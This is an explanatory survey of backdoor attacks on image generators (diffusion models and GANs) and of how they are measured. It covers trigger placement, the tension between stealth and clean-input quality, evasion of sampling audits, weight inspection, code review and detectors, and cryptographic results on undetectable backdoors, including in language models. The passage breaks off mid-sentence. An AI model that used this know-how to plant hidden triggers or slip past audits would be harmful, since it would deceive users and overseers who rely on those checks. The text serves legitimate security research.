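# Stealth, clean-input fidelity and activation reliability in backdoored image generators: how the goals conflict and how they are measured

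## What a backdoored image generator is and what it has to do

A backdoor is behaviour planted in a machine-learning model that stays dormant until a particular signal, the trigger, appears in the input. In an image generator, the trigger can be a word, a character, a phrase or a pattern in the random noise from which the image is generated. The target is what the attacker wants the trigger to produce, such as a fixed image, a patch, a swapped object or an artistic style. Inputs without the trigger are called clean inputs, and the model should keep producing its usual images for them.

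Zhai, Pu and colleagues (2023), in *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning*, give the example of the prompt "A dog sits in an opened overturned umbrella". The backdoored model draws a dog in an umbrella when given this prompt alone, and a cat instead when the trigger precedes it. That swap is harmless, but the same method could produce a pornographic picture from an innocent-looking prompt and so get past a filter that checks only the text. Zhai and colleagues also mention legitimate uses. A company can plant a backdoor as a watermark to show that it owns a model, and the owner of private data can use one to detect that somebody trained on the data without permission.

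### From noise to image

Most recent work on backdoored generators concerns diffusion models, which learn to draw by learning to undo damage. During training, the developer takes a real image $x_0$ and mixes random (Gaussian) noise into it, a little more at each of $T$ steps, until nothing of the image remains. In the standard version, the denoising diffusion probabilistic model or DDPM, a formula gives the damaged image at any step $t$ directly:

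$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\,\epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

As $t$ grows, $\bar{\alpha}_t$ falls from near 1 to near 0, so $x_t$ contains less of the picture and more of the noise $\epsilon$. A neural network, the denoiser, receives $x_t$ and $t$ and is trained to reduce the squared error of its estimate of $\epsilon$. To make a new image, the sampling program starts from pure noise, runs the denoiser, removes some of the estimated noise, and repeats until a picture is left. Different starting noise gives a different picture, so a careful comparison of two models uses the same starting noise and the same prompt for both.

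A plain DDPM takes no text, and if it was trained on faces, it generates faces. Text-to-image models take a prompt, and the one most backdoor papers use is Stable Diffusion. Its text encoder turns the prompt into an embedding $c$, a list of vectors, one for each token (a word or piece of a word). An autoencoder compresses images into smaller arrays called latents and expands latents back into images, so the denoising can be done on the smaller arrays. The denoiser, a type of network called a U-Net, predicts the noise in the latent from the latent, the step number and $c$.

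The text acts on the picture inside the denoiser's cross-attention layers. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, set out the computation. The layer derives queries $Q$ from the half-formed picture, and keys $K = W_k c$ and values $V = W_v c$ from the prompt, where $W_k$ and $W_v$ are matrices of learned weights. It then computes

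$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

where $d_k$ is the length of a query vector. Each location in the picture gets a score for every token, and the softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one. The location then receives the weighted mix of the values. Keys therefore settle which words affect a location, and values settle what those words contribute. With the umbrella prompt, the region where the animal is forming puts much of its weight on "dog", and the value for "dog" pushes that region towards a dog's shape. The text encoder gives "dog" a somewhat different vector when a trigger stands in front of it. An attacker who alters $W_v$ can send that one vector to the value for "cat" and leave plain "dog" more or less where it was.

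During sampling, the program runs the denoiser both with the prompt and with an empty prompt, and amplifies the difference between the two estimates by a factor called the guidance scale. A trigger in the prompt works through the same embedding as every other word, so guidance amplifies its effect too.

### Where attackers plant the backdoor

Attackers have found a way in through nearly every part of this machinery. The published attacks sort most usefully by what they change.

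- Noise-triggered attacks train the denoiser so that a pattern in the starting noise leads to the target. Chou, Chen and Ho (2022), in *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?*, introduced the attack BadDiffusion; TrojDiff and *VillanDiffusion* (2023) are of the same family, although VillanDiffusion can also take its trigger from a caption.
- Text-encoder attacks leave the denoiser alone. Rickrolling, by Struppek and colleagues, retrains the encoder so that a prompt with the trigger gets almost the same embedding as a prompt of the attacker's choosing.
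- Denoiser attacks fine-tune the U-Net to respond to a textual trigger. BadT2I, the attack of Zhai and colleagues, does this for patches, objects and styles.
- Attention-weight attacks edit the cross-attention matrices directly. EvilEdit changes them so that the trigger's projection lines up with the target's.
- Personalization attacks misuse tools that teach a model a new concept from a handful of pictures: textual inversion, which learns a vector for a new word, and DreamBooth, which fine-tunes the model's weights.

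*Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes an attack called MasqLoRA, which hides the backdoor in a LoRA module, a small set of extra weights that people download separately and add to a model they already have.

In BadDiffusion, a triggered run uses the same sampling program as a clean run and differs only in its starting noise. A clean run starts from noise centred on zero, $\mathcal{N}(0, I)$, and a triggered run starts from noise centred on the trigger image $g$, $\mathcal{N}(g, I)$. The denoiser has also been trained to turn this shifted noise into the target. In the demonstration by Chou and colleagues, the model generates faces, $g$ is a pair of eyeglasses, and starts that contain the eyeglasses lead to the same picture of a cat.

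These differences affect what an evaluator can find. Trying thousands of prompts will not reveal a trigger in the noise. An evaluator who compares only the denoiser's weights with those of the official release will miss Rickrolling, which alters the text encoder instead. Zhai and colleagues argue that an attack on the text encoder alone has limited power to tamper with the image, because it leaves the diffusion process unchanged.

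### Two acceptance tests

A backdoored image generator has to pass the checks a user makes before relying on it. Chou and colleagues describe a user who downloads a diffusion model from an online repository as a checkpoint, which is a file of trained weights. The accompanying description names the training dataset and reports the model's performance. The user looks at some samples and computes a standard metric, such as the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the feature statistics of two sets of images and is lower when they are more alike. If the result is similar to or better than the reported figure, the user accepts the model.

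The attacker also tests the model. They feed it triggered inputs and compute the mean squared error between the outputs and the target image, pixel by pixel. They accept the model if that error is below a threshold and the clean images are as good as the description promises. The attacker controls the training and may add training data, rewrite the training loss, or start from somebody else's clean model. The last option can take little training, as Zhai and colleagues needed as few as 2,000 iterations to put a backdoor into Stable Diffusion. In their setup, the attacker doesn't know what data the victim will test the model on, so good behaviour on a few known prompts is not enough.

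Clean-input fidelity, the requirement that the backdoored model match the original on clean inputs, comes from the user's test. The test checks fidelity only weakly, because the user has the score the attacker advertised and perhaps the dataset, but not the original model. Researchers plant the backdoor themselves, so they have both models and can compare them image by image. A checkpoint could pass the user's test and fail the researchers' if its images were as good on average as the original's but differed from them on individual prompts.

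The attacker needs the trigger to work whenever it appears and to produce the right output. Researchers measure the first requirement by the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs whose output a judge finds to contain the target. When the target is a single fixed picture, a low mean squared error between the output and that picture shows that both requirements are met. In the dog and cat example, there is no single correct picture to compare against, so a person or another model has to look at each image and decide whether it shows a cat.

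When a model takes a text prompt, its triggered images should also match the rest of that prompt. The face-drawing model took no prompt, so it had no such requirement. The triggered prompt still includes an umbrella, so if the model draws a cat on a bare floor, the user has an obvious reason to wonder what happened, even though the attacker gets the target. Content preservation is how much of the rest of the prompt still appears in the image. It applies when the target is a patch, an object or a style, but makes little sense when the attacker wants to replace the entire picture.

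Neither test measures accidental activation. Suppose the trigger consists of several words and the cat appears when only one of them is present. An FID computed over ordinary prompts would probably not reveal this, because few of those prompts contain the word. The false trigger rate is the share of inputs with only part of the trigger, or something like it, that still activate the backdoor. The problem is worst for triggers made of everyday language. Li and colleagues tested EvilEdit with the trigger "beautiful cat", a phrase that an innocent user might well type in full. Chen and colleagues use a meaning as the trigger, a particular combination of subject, action, object and scene in any wording. They had to add a term to their training objective to keep the backdoor from activating when only part of the combination is present.

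Finally, Chou and colleagues assume that the user never looks inside the checkpoint, an assumption that is now dated. Chen and colleagues expect models to often undergo a security inspection before deployment, so their attacker has to get past a detector as well as a quality check.

### Four senses of stealth

Papers in this field routinely call an attack stealthy, but the word has at least four meanings, depending on where someone checking for an attack looks.

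Stealth most often means that a backdoored model produces ordinary pictures from ordinary prompts, which is the same thing as clean-input fidelity. Zhai and colleagues, for example, require the model to keep producing diverse, high-quality images so that nobody detects the backdoor.

The trigger can also be stealthy. Rickrolling uses look-alike characters, such as the Cyrillic letter "о" in place of the Latin one. Li and colleagues tested BadT2I with a zero-width space, which is invisible on screen, and with the sentence "I like this photo." How noticeable a trigger is depends on who or what inspects the prompt. A program that lists character codes will immediately find the zero-width space that a human reader will miss. The sentence is visible to both, but there is little reason to flag it.

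The training data is a third place where a backdoor can be noticed. In their dog-and-cat attack, Zhai and colleagues change the captions of cat pictures to mention dogs, a mismatch that anyone browsing the examples could notice. This hardly matters in Chou and colleagues' scenario, where only the attacker sees the data. It matters a good deal when the attacker can only slip examples into a dataset that other people collect and train on.

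Stealth can also mean escaping detection when someone inspects the model's weights or its internal activity as it runs. *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* (2026) uses "stealth" this way for an attack called IBA, which reduces the anomalous traces in the model's internal responses. Chen and colleagues observe that attacks with a single target object tend to produce very similar cross-attention patterns across triggered prompts, which a detector can pick up however good the clean images are. Their own attack therefore spreads the target over several related objects. This kind of stealth is measured by the detection rate, the share of triggered inputs or backdoored models that a given detector flags. The detection rate means little without the false alarm rate, because a detector that flags everything also catches every backdoor.

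### Words that change meaning between papers

"Specificity" is the term used least consistently. For Chou and colleagues, a backdoored model has high specificity if triggered inputs reliably produce the designated target, and high "utility" if it performs well when the backdoor is inactive. *BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses the same pair of terms. But *Awakening the Hydra* (2026), which plants several backdoors in one model, uses "trigger specificity" for whether the backdoor is selective, meaning that a concept stays normal without its matching trigger and each trigger produces its own target.

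A model can have perfect specificity in one sense and none in the other. If a model drew a cat for every prompt about a dog, with or without the trigger, its specificity would be perfect in Chou and colleagues' sense, because every triggered prompt would produce a cat, but it would have no specificity in the selective sense. Readers therefore need to check whether the evaluation behind a high specificity score included prompts with a missing, partial or wrong trigger.

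The term "fidelity" can mislead in the same way. Rawat and colleagues, who planted backdoors in generative adversarial networks (GANs, an older type of image generator), use it for how closely the triggered output matches the target. Clean-input fidelity concerns images generated without the trigger. A model could therefore have excellent fidelity in Rawat and colleagues' sense even if its ordinary images had visibly deteriorated.

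"Utility" usually means clean-input fidelity, but papers differ in what they compare the model against. Chou and colleagues describe a user who checks image quality relative to the training dataset. Zhai and colleagues preserve utility with a loss that compares the model's noise predictions with those of a frozen clean copy, which is closer to measuring whether the model has changed.

### The BackdoorDM benchmark

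Scores from separate papers are hard to compare because the attacks, targets and terms vary so much. BackdoorDM tries to bring the main methods into one benchmark. The final version, published by Lin and colleagues at NeurIPS 2025, includes nine attacks, four defences and three visualization tools. It supplements the established metrics with a single procedure in which a multimodal large language model, which can process images as well as text, evaluates the generated images.

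The benchmark sorts attacks by target as well as by method. A backdoored classifier can only give the wrong label, but Lin and colleagues distinguish five types of target for image generators, including a fixed image, an added patch, a replaced object and an added style. The same attack can have versions with different targets. The results list separate pixel, object and style versions of BadT2I, and two versions of Rickrolling. One Rickrolling version swaps the user's whole prompt for another, while the other keeps the prompt and changes the style. An image that has lost everything the user asked for is a success for the prompt-swapping version but a failure for the style version, so a single score for Rickrolling would hide this difference.

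The base models are modest by current standards. The February 2025 version used DDPM for attacks without text and Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022) for attacks with text; the released results also cover Stable Diffusion 2.0. All of these use a U-Net as the denoiser. Newer generators such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 use a transformer instead, and Li and colleagues, among others, have begun to test on them. For most attacks, the published measurements come from U-Net models, and an attack that edits particular U-Net layers may perform differently in another architecture.

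## Why the goals can conflict

An attacker needs one network to produce ordinary images from almost every input and very different images from a few trigger inputs. If the network's output changes smoothly with its input, inputs close to a trigger will produce images that are neither ordinary nor what the attacker wants. *The Devil is in the GAN* (Rawat, Levacher and Sinn, 2021) makes this intuition precise and measures how much it hinders an attacker. The paper deals mainly with GANs, in which a generator $G$ turns a random vector $z$ into an image in a single pass, without a prompt. The vector $z$ plays the same role as the starting noise in a diffusion model.

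### Two objectives and what they require

Suppose users draw $z$ from a distribution $P_{\text{sample}}$, usually a standard normal, and normal images follow a distribution $P_{\text{data}}$. The attacker chooses a distribution of trigger inputs, $P_{\text{trigger}}$, and a distribution of target images, $P_{\text{target}}$. They want a backdoored generator $G^*$ with two properties:

$$\text{(O1)}\quad G^*(Z^*) \sim P_{\text{target}} \quad \text{for } Z^* \sim P_{\text{trigger}}$$

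$$\text{(O2)}\quad G^*(Z) \sim P_{\text{data}} \quad \text{for } Z \sim P_{\text{sample}}$$

Rawat and colleagues call O1 "target fidelity" and O2 "attack stealth". O1 requires that the trigger always works and that the content is always right. O2 is a loose form of clean-input fidelity, because the clean images as a whole must look like normal data but a given $z$ need not produce the same image as before. It covers stealth only as judged from clean outputs.

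Their two propositions use the idea of a distribution's support, which is roughly the set of values it can produce. Proposition 1 gives two necessary conditions. The support of $P_{\text{trigger}}$ must be at least as large as that of $P_{\text{target}}$, because one input vector yields only one picture. And if target images never coincide with normal images, the trigger inputs must have zero probability under $P_{\text{sample}}$. Otherwise clean users would occasionally draw a trigger and see the target, which would violate O2. An attacker can meet this second condition with a trigger that looks like any other random draw, because every single vector has probability zero under a continuous distribution.

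The trouble comes from the trigger's neighbours. Proposition 2 has four premises:

- the trigger inputs lie within the support of $P_{\text{sample}}$;
- every target image is at least a distance $\epsilon > 0$ from every normal image;
- $G^*$ is continuous;
- $G^*$ produces a target image from every trigger input.

It follows that

$$\Pr_{Z \sim P_{\text{sample}}}\left[\,G^*(Z) \notin \text{supp}(P_{\text{data}})\,\right] > 0 .$$

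A continuous generator that meets O1 exactly can't also meet O2 exactly. For any trigger $z^*$, continuity guarantees a radius $\delta$ such that every $z$ closer than $\delta$ to $z^*$ gives an image closer than $\epsilon$ to the target. No such image can be normal. Since $z^*$ lies in the support of $P_{\text{sample}}$, clean users land in this small ball with positive probability. Rawat and colleagues call this probability the "detection probability", but it is the chance that a clean sample comes out abnormal, not a measure of any detector's performance.

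An attacker can shrink the ball by making $G^*$ steep. If $L$ is the generator's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which it stretches distances between inputs, the radius is at least $\epsilon / L$. Ordinary training works against this because, according to *Disconnected Manifold Learning for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018), stable training procedures and regularization discourage functions that change so abruptly. The attacker can also put the trigger far from the origin, where clean inputs almost never fall, but this may leave unusual weights and biases in the first layers.

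### How rare the spill-over can be

The probability that a clean input produces an abnormal image can be positive but extremely small. Rawat and colleagues give the example of a 128-dimensional input and a trigger whose components are all positive. Suppose the backdoor affects not only the trigger but every vector with all-positive components, so that each produces an abnormal image. Each component of a clean input is positive with probability one half, so the chance of an abnormal image is $2^{-128}$, or about $3 \times 10^{-39}$. A million samples would contain about $3 \times 10^{-33}$ abnormal images on average.

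This doesn't depend on the region's unusual shape. Their experiments use 100-dimensional inputs, and two clean inputs typically lie about 14 units apart. A standard tail bound shows that a ball of radius 5 around the origin contains less than $2 \times 10^{-14}$ of the probability, and a ball of the same size centered anywhere else contains even less. A generator could therefore produce the target from every input within 5 units of the trigger, and an auditor who looked at a billion samples would very probably never see it.

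An auditor who did find a strange image would still have to explain it. Tanielian, Issenhuth and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Disconnected Manifolds*, proved that a Lipschitz generator with normally distributed input must produce some images that belong nowhere whenever its real data falls into separate clusters, backdoor or no backdoor. For two equally likely clusters a distance $D$ apart, the share $\bar\alpha$ of generated images that fall on real data satisfies

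$$\bar\alpha + \frac{D}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,L}\, e^{-\Phi^{-1}(\bar\alpha/2)^2/2} \le 1,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. With $D = L$ this caps $\bar\alpha$ at about 0.64. The loss is so large because each cluster takes half of the inputs and the border between them runs through the middle of the distribution. A backdoor's target needs no share of the clean inputs at all, so its border can be tiny. But a strange image is weak evidence of a backdoor when clean generators make strange images too.

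### Noise triggers and text prompts

BadDiffusion uses a shifted noise distribution, $\mathcal{N}(g, I)$, as its trigger rather than a single point. The clean noise $\mathcal{N}(0, I)$ can produce every vector that the shifted noise can, so Proposition 1 rules out meeting both objectives exactly. By a standard result on telling two normal distributions apart, the share of triggered runs that miss the target plus the share of clean runs that hit it must be at least $2\Phi(-\lVert g \rVert / 2)$. For a faint trigger with $\lVert g \rVert = 2$, this bound is 0.32, which is a serious conflict. A trigger that shifts 400 pixel values by one unit each has $\lVert g \rVert = 20$, and the bound drops to about $10^{-23}$.

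Proposition 2 is much weaker for text prompts because they are discrete, and nothing lies between a prompt and the same prompt with one more character. If ordinary users never type the trigger, triggered prompts lie outside the support of normal inputs and the proposition doesn't apply. If they do type it, they get the target every time, which is the danger with a trigger such as "beautiful cat". The conflict therefore depends on how common the trigger is in ordinary language, not on steepness.

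The premise that targets lie apart from normal data also needs qualifying. A cat in an umbrella is a normal picture, and it is wrong only as the output for a prompt about a dog. For a prompted model, O2 therefore requires the images for each clean prompt to follow the normal distribution for that prompt.

Inside the model, a prompt becomes an embedding made of continuous numbers, and the denoiser's output varies continuously with them. Embeddings close enough to that of a triggered prompt therefore also produce something like the target. Real prompts reach only scattered points of the embedding space, so this region may contain no other prompt, but any innocent prompt that does fall inside it will set off the backdoor at least partly. An auditor who has the weights can also feed in embeddings that no prompt would produce.

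### A separate path meets both objectives

The two objectives don't contradict each other in principle. Rawat and colleagues describe a trivial attack that satisfies both perfectly:

$$G^*(z) = \mathbb{1}[z \notin \text{supp}(P_{\text{trigger}})]\cdot G(z) + \mathbb{1}[z \in \text{supp}(P_{\text{trigger}})]\cdot G_{\text{target}}(z)$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The program runs a second generator if the input is a trigger and the original generator if it isn't. This switch is not continuous, so Proposition 2 doesn't apply and the backdoor doesn't affect outputs for other inputs. The attacker needs a pretrained generator to wrap but no training data.

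The attacker gives up stealth against inspection of the model. Anyone who can see the network's computation graph, which shows how its operations connect, will find a test on the input and two generators side by side, but someone who can only send inputs and look at images has practically no chance of detecting the backdoor. Rawat and colleagues therefore regard access to the model's internals as essential for defence.

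Reviewers can miss the extra path even when it is visible. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026) reports a code-review study in which 14 participants compared clean and backdoored implementations of two models that process images and text. Before any warning, 8 participants preferred the backdoored version of one model and 10 preferred that of the other. After being told that a backdoor might be present, one participant found the mechanism, and only in one of the models. Childress, Collyer and Knapp (2025), in *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning*, cite an earlier study in which 37% of professional reviewers noticed an inserted sub-graph. They add that attackers can spread the trigger logic over several layers, or insert it when the model is compiled, which leaves the source code clean. Rawat and colleagues' claim that a defender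 can easily detect the bypass therefore holds when the bypass is crude and the defender examines the graph itself, preferably with a tool.

### One loss for two goals

An attacker who wants to keep the standard architecture has to train the same network to produce both normal images and the target. Simply adding target pictures to the training data works badly. With $p$ target pictures among $n$ normal ones, a GAN generates the target for about $p/(p+n)$ of all inputs, including clean ones. Rawat and colleagues needed a share of at least 10% to get a decent target, and at that level the clean outputs were poor and training was unstable.

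Salem, Sautter and colleagues (2020) had already found a better method in *BAAAN*. A GAN's generator learns from a discriminator, a second network that tries to tell generated images from real ones. *BAAAN* used two discriminators, each contributing half of the generator's objective. One compared images from clean noise with normal data, and the other compared images from triggered noise with target data. The trigger was a value of −100 in the last position of the noise vector, far outside the range of clean draws. On clean inputs, the FID was 0.8% worse than a clean model's for handwritten digits (MNIST) and slightly better for small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) and faces. This was an easy test, though, because the targets were subsets of the normal data, such as the digits 0 to 4. Target and normal images therefore overlapped, and the continuous generator had no gap to cross between them.

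Rawat and colleagues replaced the fixed halves with an adjustable weight $\lambda$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{stealth}} + \lambda \cdot \mathcal{L}_{\text{fidelity}}$$

With one trigger and one target picture, the fidelity term is the squared distance $\lVert G^*(z_{\text{trigger}}) - x_{\text{target}} \rVert^2$, where $G^*$ is the backdoored generator. The stealth term depends on the attack. TrAIL trains a generator from scratch and uses the ordinary GAN loss. ReD and ReX start from a clean generator $G$ and penalize any change to its output on clean inputs $Z$, $\mathbb{E}\,\lVert G^*(Z) - G(Z) \rVert^2$. ReD retrains the existing layers, while ReX freezes them and trains extra units alongside them.

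If a network could bring both loss terms to zero, the same solution would be best for every positive $\lambda$. When it can't, a larger $\lambda$ makes the network reproduce the target more accurately but generate worse images from clean inputs. How much the results depend on $\lambda$ therefore indicates how strongly the goals conflict in that network.

The general objective that Lin and colleagues wrote down for diffusion models in BackdoorDM has the same shape:

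$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha \mathcal{L}^{(y)}_{\text{Bkd}} + \beta \mathcal{L}^{(\epsilon)}_{\text{Bkd}} + \gamma \mathcal{L}_{\text{Uty}}$$

The first term trains the response to a trigger in the text $y$, and the second trains the response to a trigger in the noise $\epsilon$. The last, the utility term, is the squared difference between the backdoored and clean models' outputs on clean inputs, as in ReD and ReX. For a model without prompts, $\alpha$ is zero and $\lambda$ corresponds to $\beta/\gamma$. For text triggers, $\lambda$ corresponds to $\alpha/\gamma$, which is 1 for BadT2I and EvilEdit and 0.1 for Rickrolling. Rickrolling's loss compares text embeddings and BadT2I's compares noise predictions, which are on different scales, so these ratios do not show that Rickrolling puts ten times less emphasis on its target.

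Lin and colleagues' loss also requires more than Rawat and colleagues' does. For many attacks, its text term compares the triggered image with what the clean model would draw for an altered prompt. In the umbrella example, the altered prompt replaces "dog" with "cat" and keeps everything else, so the loss rewards preserving the other content as well as producing the target. Neither loss has a separate term for partial triggers. Only the clean-input term discourages accidental activation, and only if the clean inputs happen to include some that almost contain the trigger.

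### What the experiments found

Rawat and colleagues tested the attacks on two convolutional GANs, one for MNIST and one for CIFAR-10, and on a variational autoencoder (VAE) for MNIST. They chose an icon of a devil's face as the target because it looks nothing like a digit or a photograph. They drew the trigger at random from the normal input distribution and averaged their results over five such draws.

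Raising $\lambda$ from 0.001 to 1,000 on the two GANs brought the triggered image closer to the target but pushed clean images further from the originals. The conflict was weak, since every value between 1 and 100 gave an effective attack. TrAIL and ReD were more sensitive to $\lambda$ than ReX was. The conflict may look weaker than it is because training stopped once the triggered image was close enough to the target, which would hide some of the difference between $\lambda$ values.

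The table below gives their main results at $\lambda = 1$, all as squared distances. Target distortion is the distance from the triggered image to the target. Expected distortion is the average distance between the images that the backdoored and clean generators make from the same clean input. The last two columns show how close a defender gets to the target by drawing a million clean samples and keeping the nearest, and by using gradient descent to search for an input that reproduces it.

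| Generator | Attack | Target distortion | Expected distortion | Nearest of a million | Nearest by search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST GAN | none | – | 0 | 1820.4 | 820.64 |
| | BAAAN | 0.143 | – | 1824.3 | 0.0814 |
| | TrAIL | 0.156 | – | 882.0 | 0.0983 |
| | ReD | 0.008 | 0.110 | 1814.1 | 0.0021 |
| | ReX | 0.407 | 0.005 | 1814.1 | 815.51 |
| MNIST VAE | none | – | 0 | 1756.9 | 961.12 |
| | TrAIL | 1.9957 | – | 1792.2 | 0.3733 |
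| | ReD | 0.0419 | 2.0549 | 1760.0 | 0.0274 |
| | ReX | 0.5094 | 0.0001 | 1756.9 | 0.0238 |
| CIFAR-10 GAN | none | – | 0 | 1078.2 | 263.19 |
| | BAAAN | 1.023 | – | 337.3 | 0.2179 |
| | TrAIL | 2.261 | – | 857.1 | 0.5112 |
| | ReD | 0.0029 | 1.313 | 1069.1 | 0.0024 |
| | ReX | 0.0030 | 0.0028 | 1078.2 | 362.50 |

The ReD row for the MNIST GAN shows how badly sampling can fail. The nearest of a million sampled images was at a squared distance of 1814.1 from the devil's face, about the same as for a generator with no backdoor, while the search found one at 0.0021. The spill-over of Proposition 2 must exist in this generator, but it was too rare to appear in the sample. Some attacks did leak into clean samples, including TrAIL on the MNIST GAN and BAAAN on CIFAR-10. In both cases, the squared distance from the target to the nearest clean sample was less than half that for the generator without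 a backdoor, though the sample was still far from a copy.

Both methods failed to detect ReX on the two GANs. Rawat and colleagues suspect that the split between original and added units deprives the search of usable gradients. They found the target by searching for inputs that strongly activate the added units, but a defender would need to know which units those are. Even the ordinary search had a large advantage, because they gave it the target picture. A defender who doesn't know what the attacker planted has to guess or look for anything odd.

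ReX achieves this through a structural change that a defender can see, as the separate path did. Its enlarged weight matrices contain blocks of zeros where original and added units don't connect. Rawat and colleagues avoided such zeros in StyleGAN, a large generator of realistic faces, by replacing a layer that copied a vector with a trainable one, which enlarged the model by about 18%. The new weights looked normal, and searching for the target seemed to be the only way to find the backdoor. Pixel values for clean inputs changed by just over 2% on average. The attack took less than a day on one graphics processor, compared with more than 41 days for training the original model.

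### Whether spare capacity softens the conflict

Rawat and colleagues believe that $\lambda$ mattered so little because the GANs, with over 2.3 million parameters, had far more capacity than they needed. They expect smaller models to need more careful tuning. Their own VAE has only 195,000 parameters, and its FID hardly changed either. Compared image by image, however, ReD's expected distortion was about 19 times as high on the VAE as on the MNIST GAN (2.05 against 0.11), and ReD still reproduced the target less exactly on the VAE. That fits the explanation, but a VAE differs from a GAN in much more than size. A proper test, which they didn't run, would train one architecture at several sizes and repeat the $\lambda$ sweep at each.

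Hiding one fixed picture in an image generator sacrifices almost no fidelity, but the loss grows when the backdoor has a harder task. When half of the input vector could take any value and still trigger the devil's face, ReD's expected distortion on MNIST rose from 0.11 to 1.7 and its target distortion from 0.008 to 7.8. When the target was a whole range of clothing pictures, which meant hiding a second generator inside the first, the attacker had to choose between better clothes and more faithful digits. ReD drew better clothes than ReX (an FID of 1.0 against 3.7), but its expected distortion on the clean digits was 20 times as high as ReX's.

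An attack on WaveGAN, which generates short audio clips, supports the same conclusion. ReD and ReX reproduced the target sound equally well, but expected distortion was 3028.9 for ReD and 1.4 for ReX. ReX both added units and froze the original weights, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these two changes.

Pruning gives more direct evidence. Rawat and colleagues switched off the half of one layer's activations that were weakest on clean inputs. This barely changed clean images but severely degraded the targets planted by TrAIL, ReD and ReX, as one would expect if those backdoors occupied units that normal images hardly use. The target planted by BAAAN survived, so not every backdoor depends on such units.

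*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) formalizes spare capacity in classifiers as memorization capacity, the number of separate sets of irrelevant inputs to which a classifier can attach arbitrary labels without changing its predictions on real data. If this number is zero, no backdoor can succeed in its setting. The paper's simplest example is a linear classifier in $d$ dimensions whose data fills only $s < d$ of them. The weights along the unused directions have no effect on real data, so an attacker can use one of those directions as the trigger without changing any clean prediction. Whether a backdoor can succeed depends on how much freedom is left after the classifier fits the data, and the number of parameters is only a rough proxy for that freedom.

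This explains BAAAN's trigger of −100 rather well, since that trigger also lies where normal inputs never fall. It explains Rawat and colleagues' triggers less well, because those were ordinary draws from the normal input distribution and clean inputs could fall on every side of them. For triggers like these, the attacker needs a generator flexible enough for its output to change very sharply around one point.

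### What cryptography proves about hidden backdoors

A backdoor that escapes a million samples or a gradient search might still be found by another method. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that no efficient algorithm can detect certain backdoors in classifiers. The attacker holds a secret key and can use it to alter any input slightly so that the classifier's answer changes. The backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the classifier from an honestly trained one by querying it, and white-box undetectable if this remains true when the algorithm can also read the weights.

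Goldwasser and colleagues' first construction works for any classifier and relies on digital signatures, which anyone can check with a public key but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The backdoored model treats part of each input as a message and part as a signature. A signature checker runs beside the original classifier and overrides it whenever the signature is valid. Without the secret key, no efficient algorithm can find even one input on which the original and backdoored models disagree. The checker is again a separate path, and they don't try to hide it from someone who reads the network. It is still a large improvement for the attacker over the simple bypass, whose test reveals the trigger, because someone who finds the checker learns that there is a backdoor but can't activate it.

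The second construction is white-box undetectable but covers only models with a single hidden layer whose weights are random and never trained. The attacker draws those weights from a distribution with a secret pattern. Spotting the pattern would require solving lattice problems that cryptographers assume to be hard. Adding the key to an input flips the sign of every hidden feature and therefore the answer. However, anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to obtain the key. Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, removed this weakness and allowed any training method, provided that the developer then scrambles the finished network with a strong form of cryptographic obfuscation. They describe their constructions as purely theoretical.

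The signature argument should also apply to image generators, because it doesn't depend on the output being a label. A checker could read a signature from the digits of the noise vector and switch to a second generator. Text prompts are harder to use because a valid signature would look like a long string of gibberish. Kalavasis and colleagues face this problem with language models, where they can't hide the signal in the last digits of a number, so they use steganography, which conceals a message in innocent-looking text.

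The white-box result doesn't obviously carry over to image generators. Developers train all the layers of a generator, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether their hidden pattern would survive such training. Flipping a sign also gives only the opposite label, whereas a generator has to produce a particular picture, so its weights must contain information about that picture. Classifiers also have an advantage in defense. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows how to remove some backdoors without detecting them, but the method relies on properties of the correct labels, and a prompt has no single correct image.

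*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that attackers who work only through poisoned training examples can't reach this level of secrecy. If a training procedure can learn from labelled examples which inputs are triggers, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn the same rule. Kaneko tested this on language models with two secret rules over lists of 16 numbers. When the rule depended on one secret position, attackers reached accuracies of 0.86 to 0.94 and defenders 0.85 to 0.93. When it mixed all the positions with secret weights, both stayed at chance. The proof requires a reliable test of whether the backdoor fired. Kaneko's experiments used an exact text match, but image outputs are harder to judge. The proof also assumes that the defender has examples of the trigger, which somebody who has just downloaded an image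 generator doesn't have.

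## Measuring quality on ordinary inputs

In the GAN experiments, Rawat and colleagues compared the backdoored and clean generators image by image. Papers on diffusion models usually report FID first, a less strict measure that needs a set of real photographs but not the clean model.

### How FID works

The usual protocol for text-to-image models starts with captions from MS-COCO, a public collection of photographs with short written descriptions. Zhai and colleagues picked 10,000 captions at random from its validation set and had each model generate images for them. The calculation then has four steps:

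1. Run the generated images and the real reference images through Inception-v3, a network that learned to sort about a million ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes.
2. Take the 2,048 numbers in the network's second-to-last layer as each image's features.
3. For each set of images, compute the mean $\mu$ of the features and their covariance matrix $\Sigma$.
4. Treat each set as a normal distribution and compute the squared Fréchet distance between the two:

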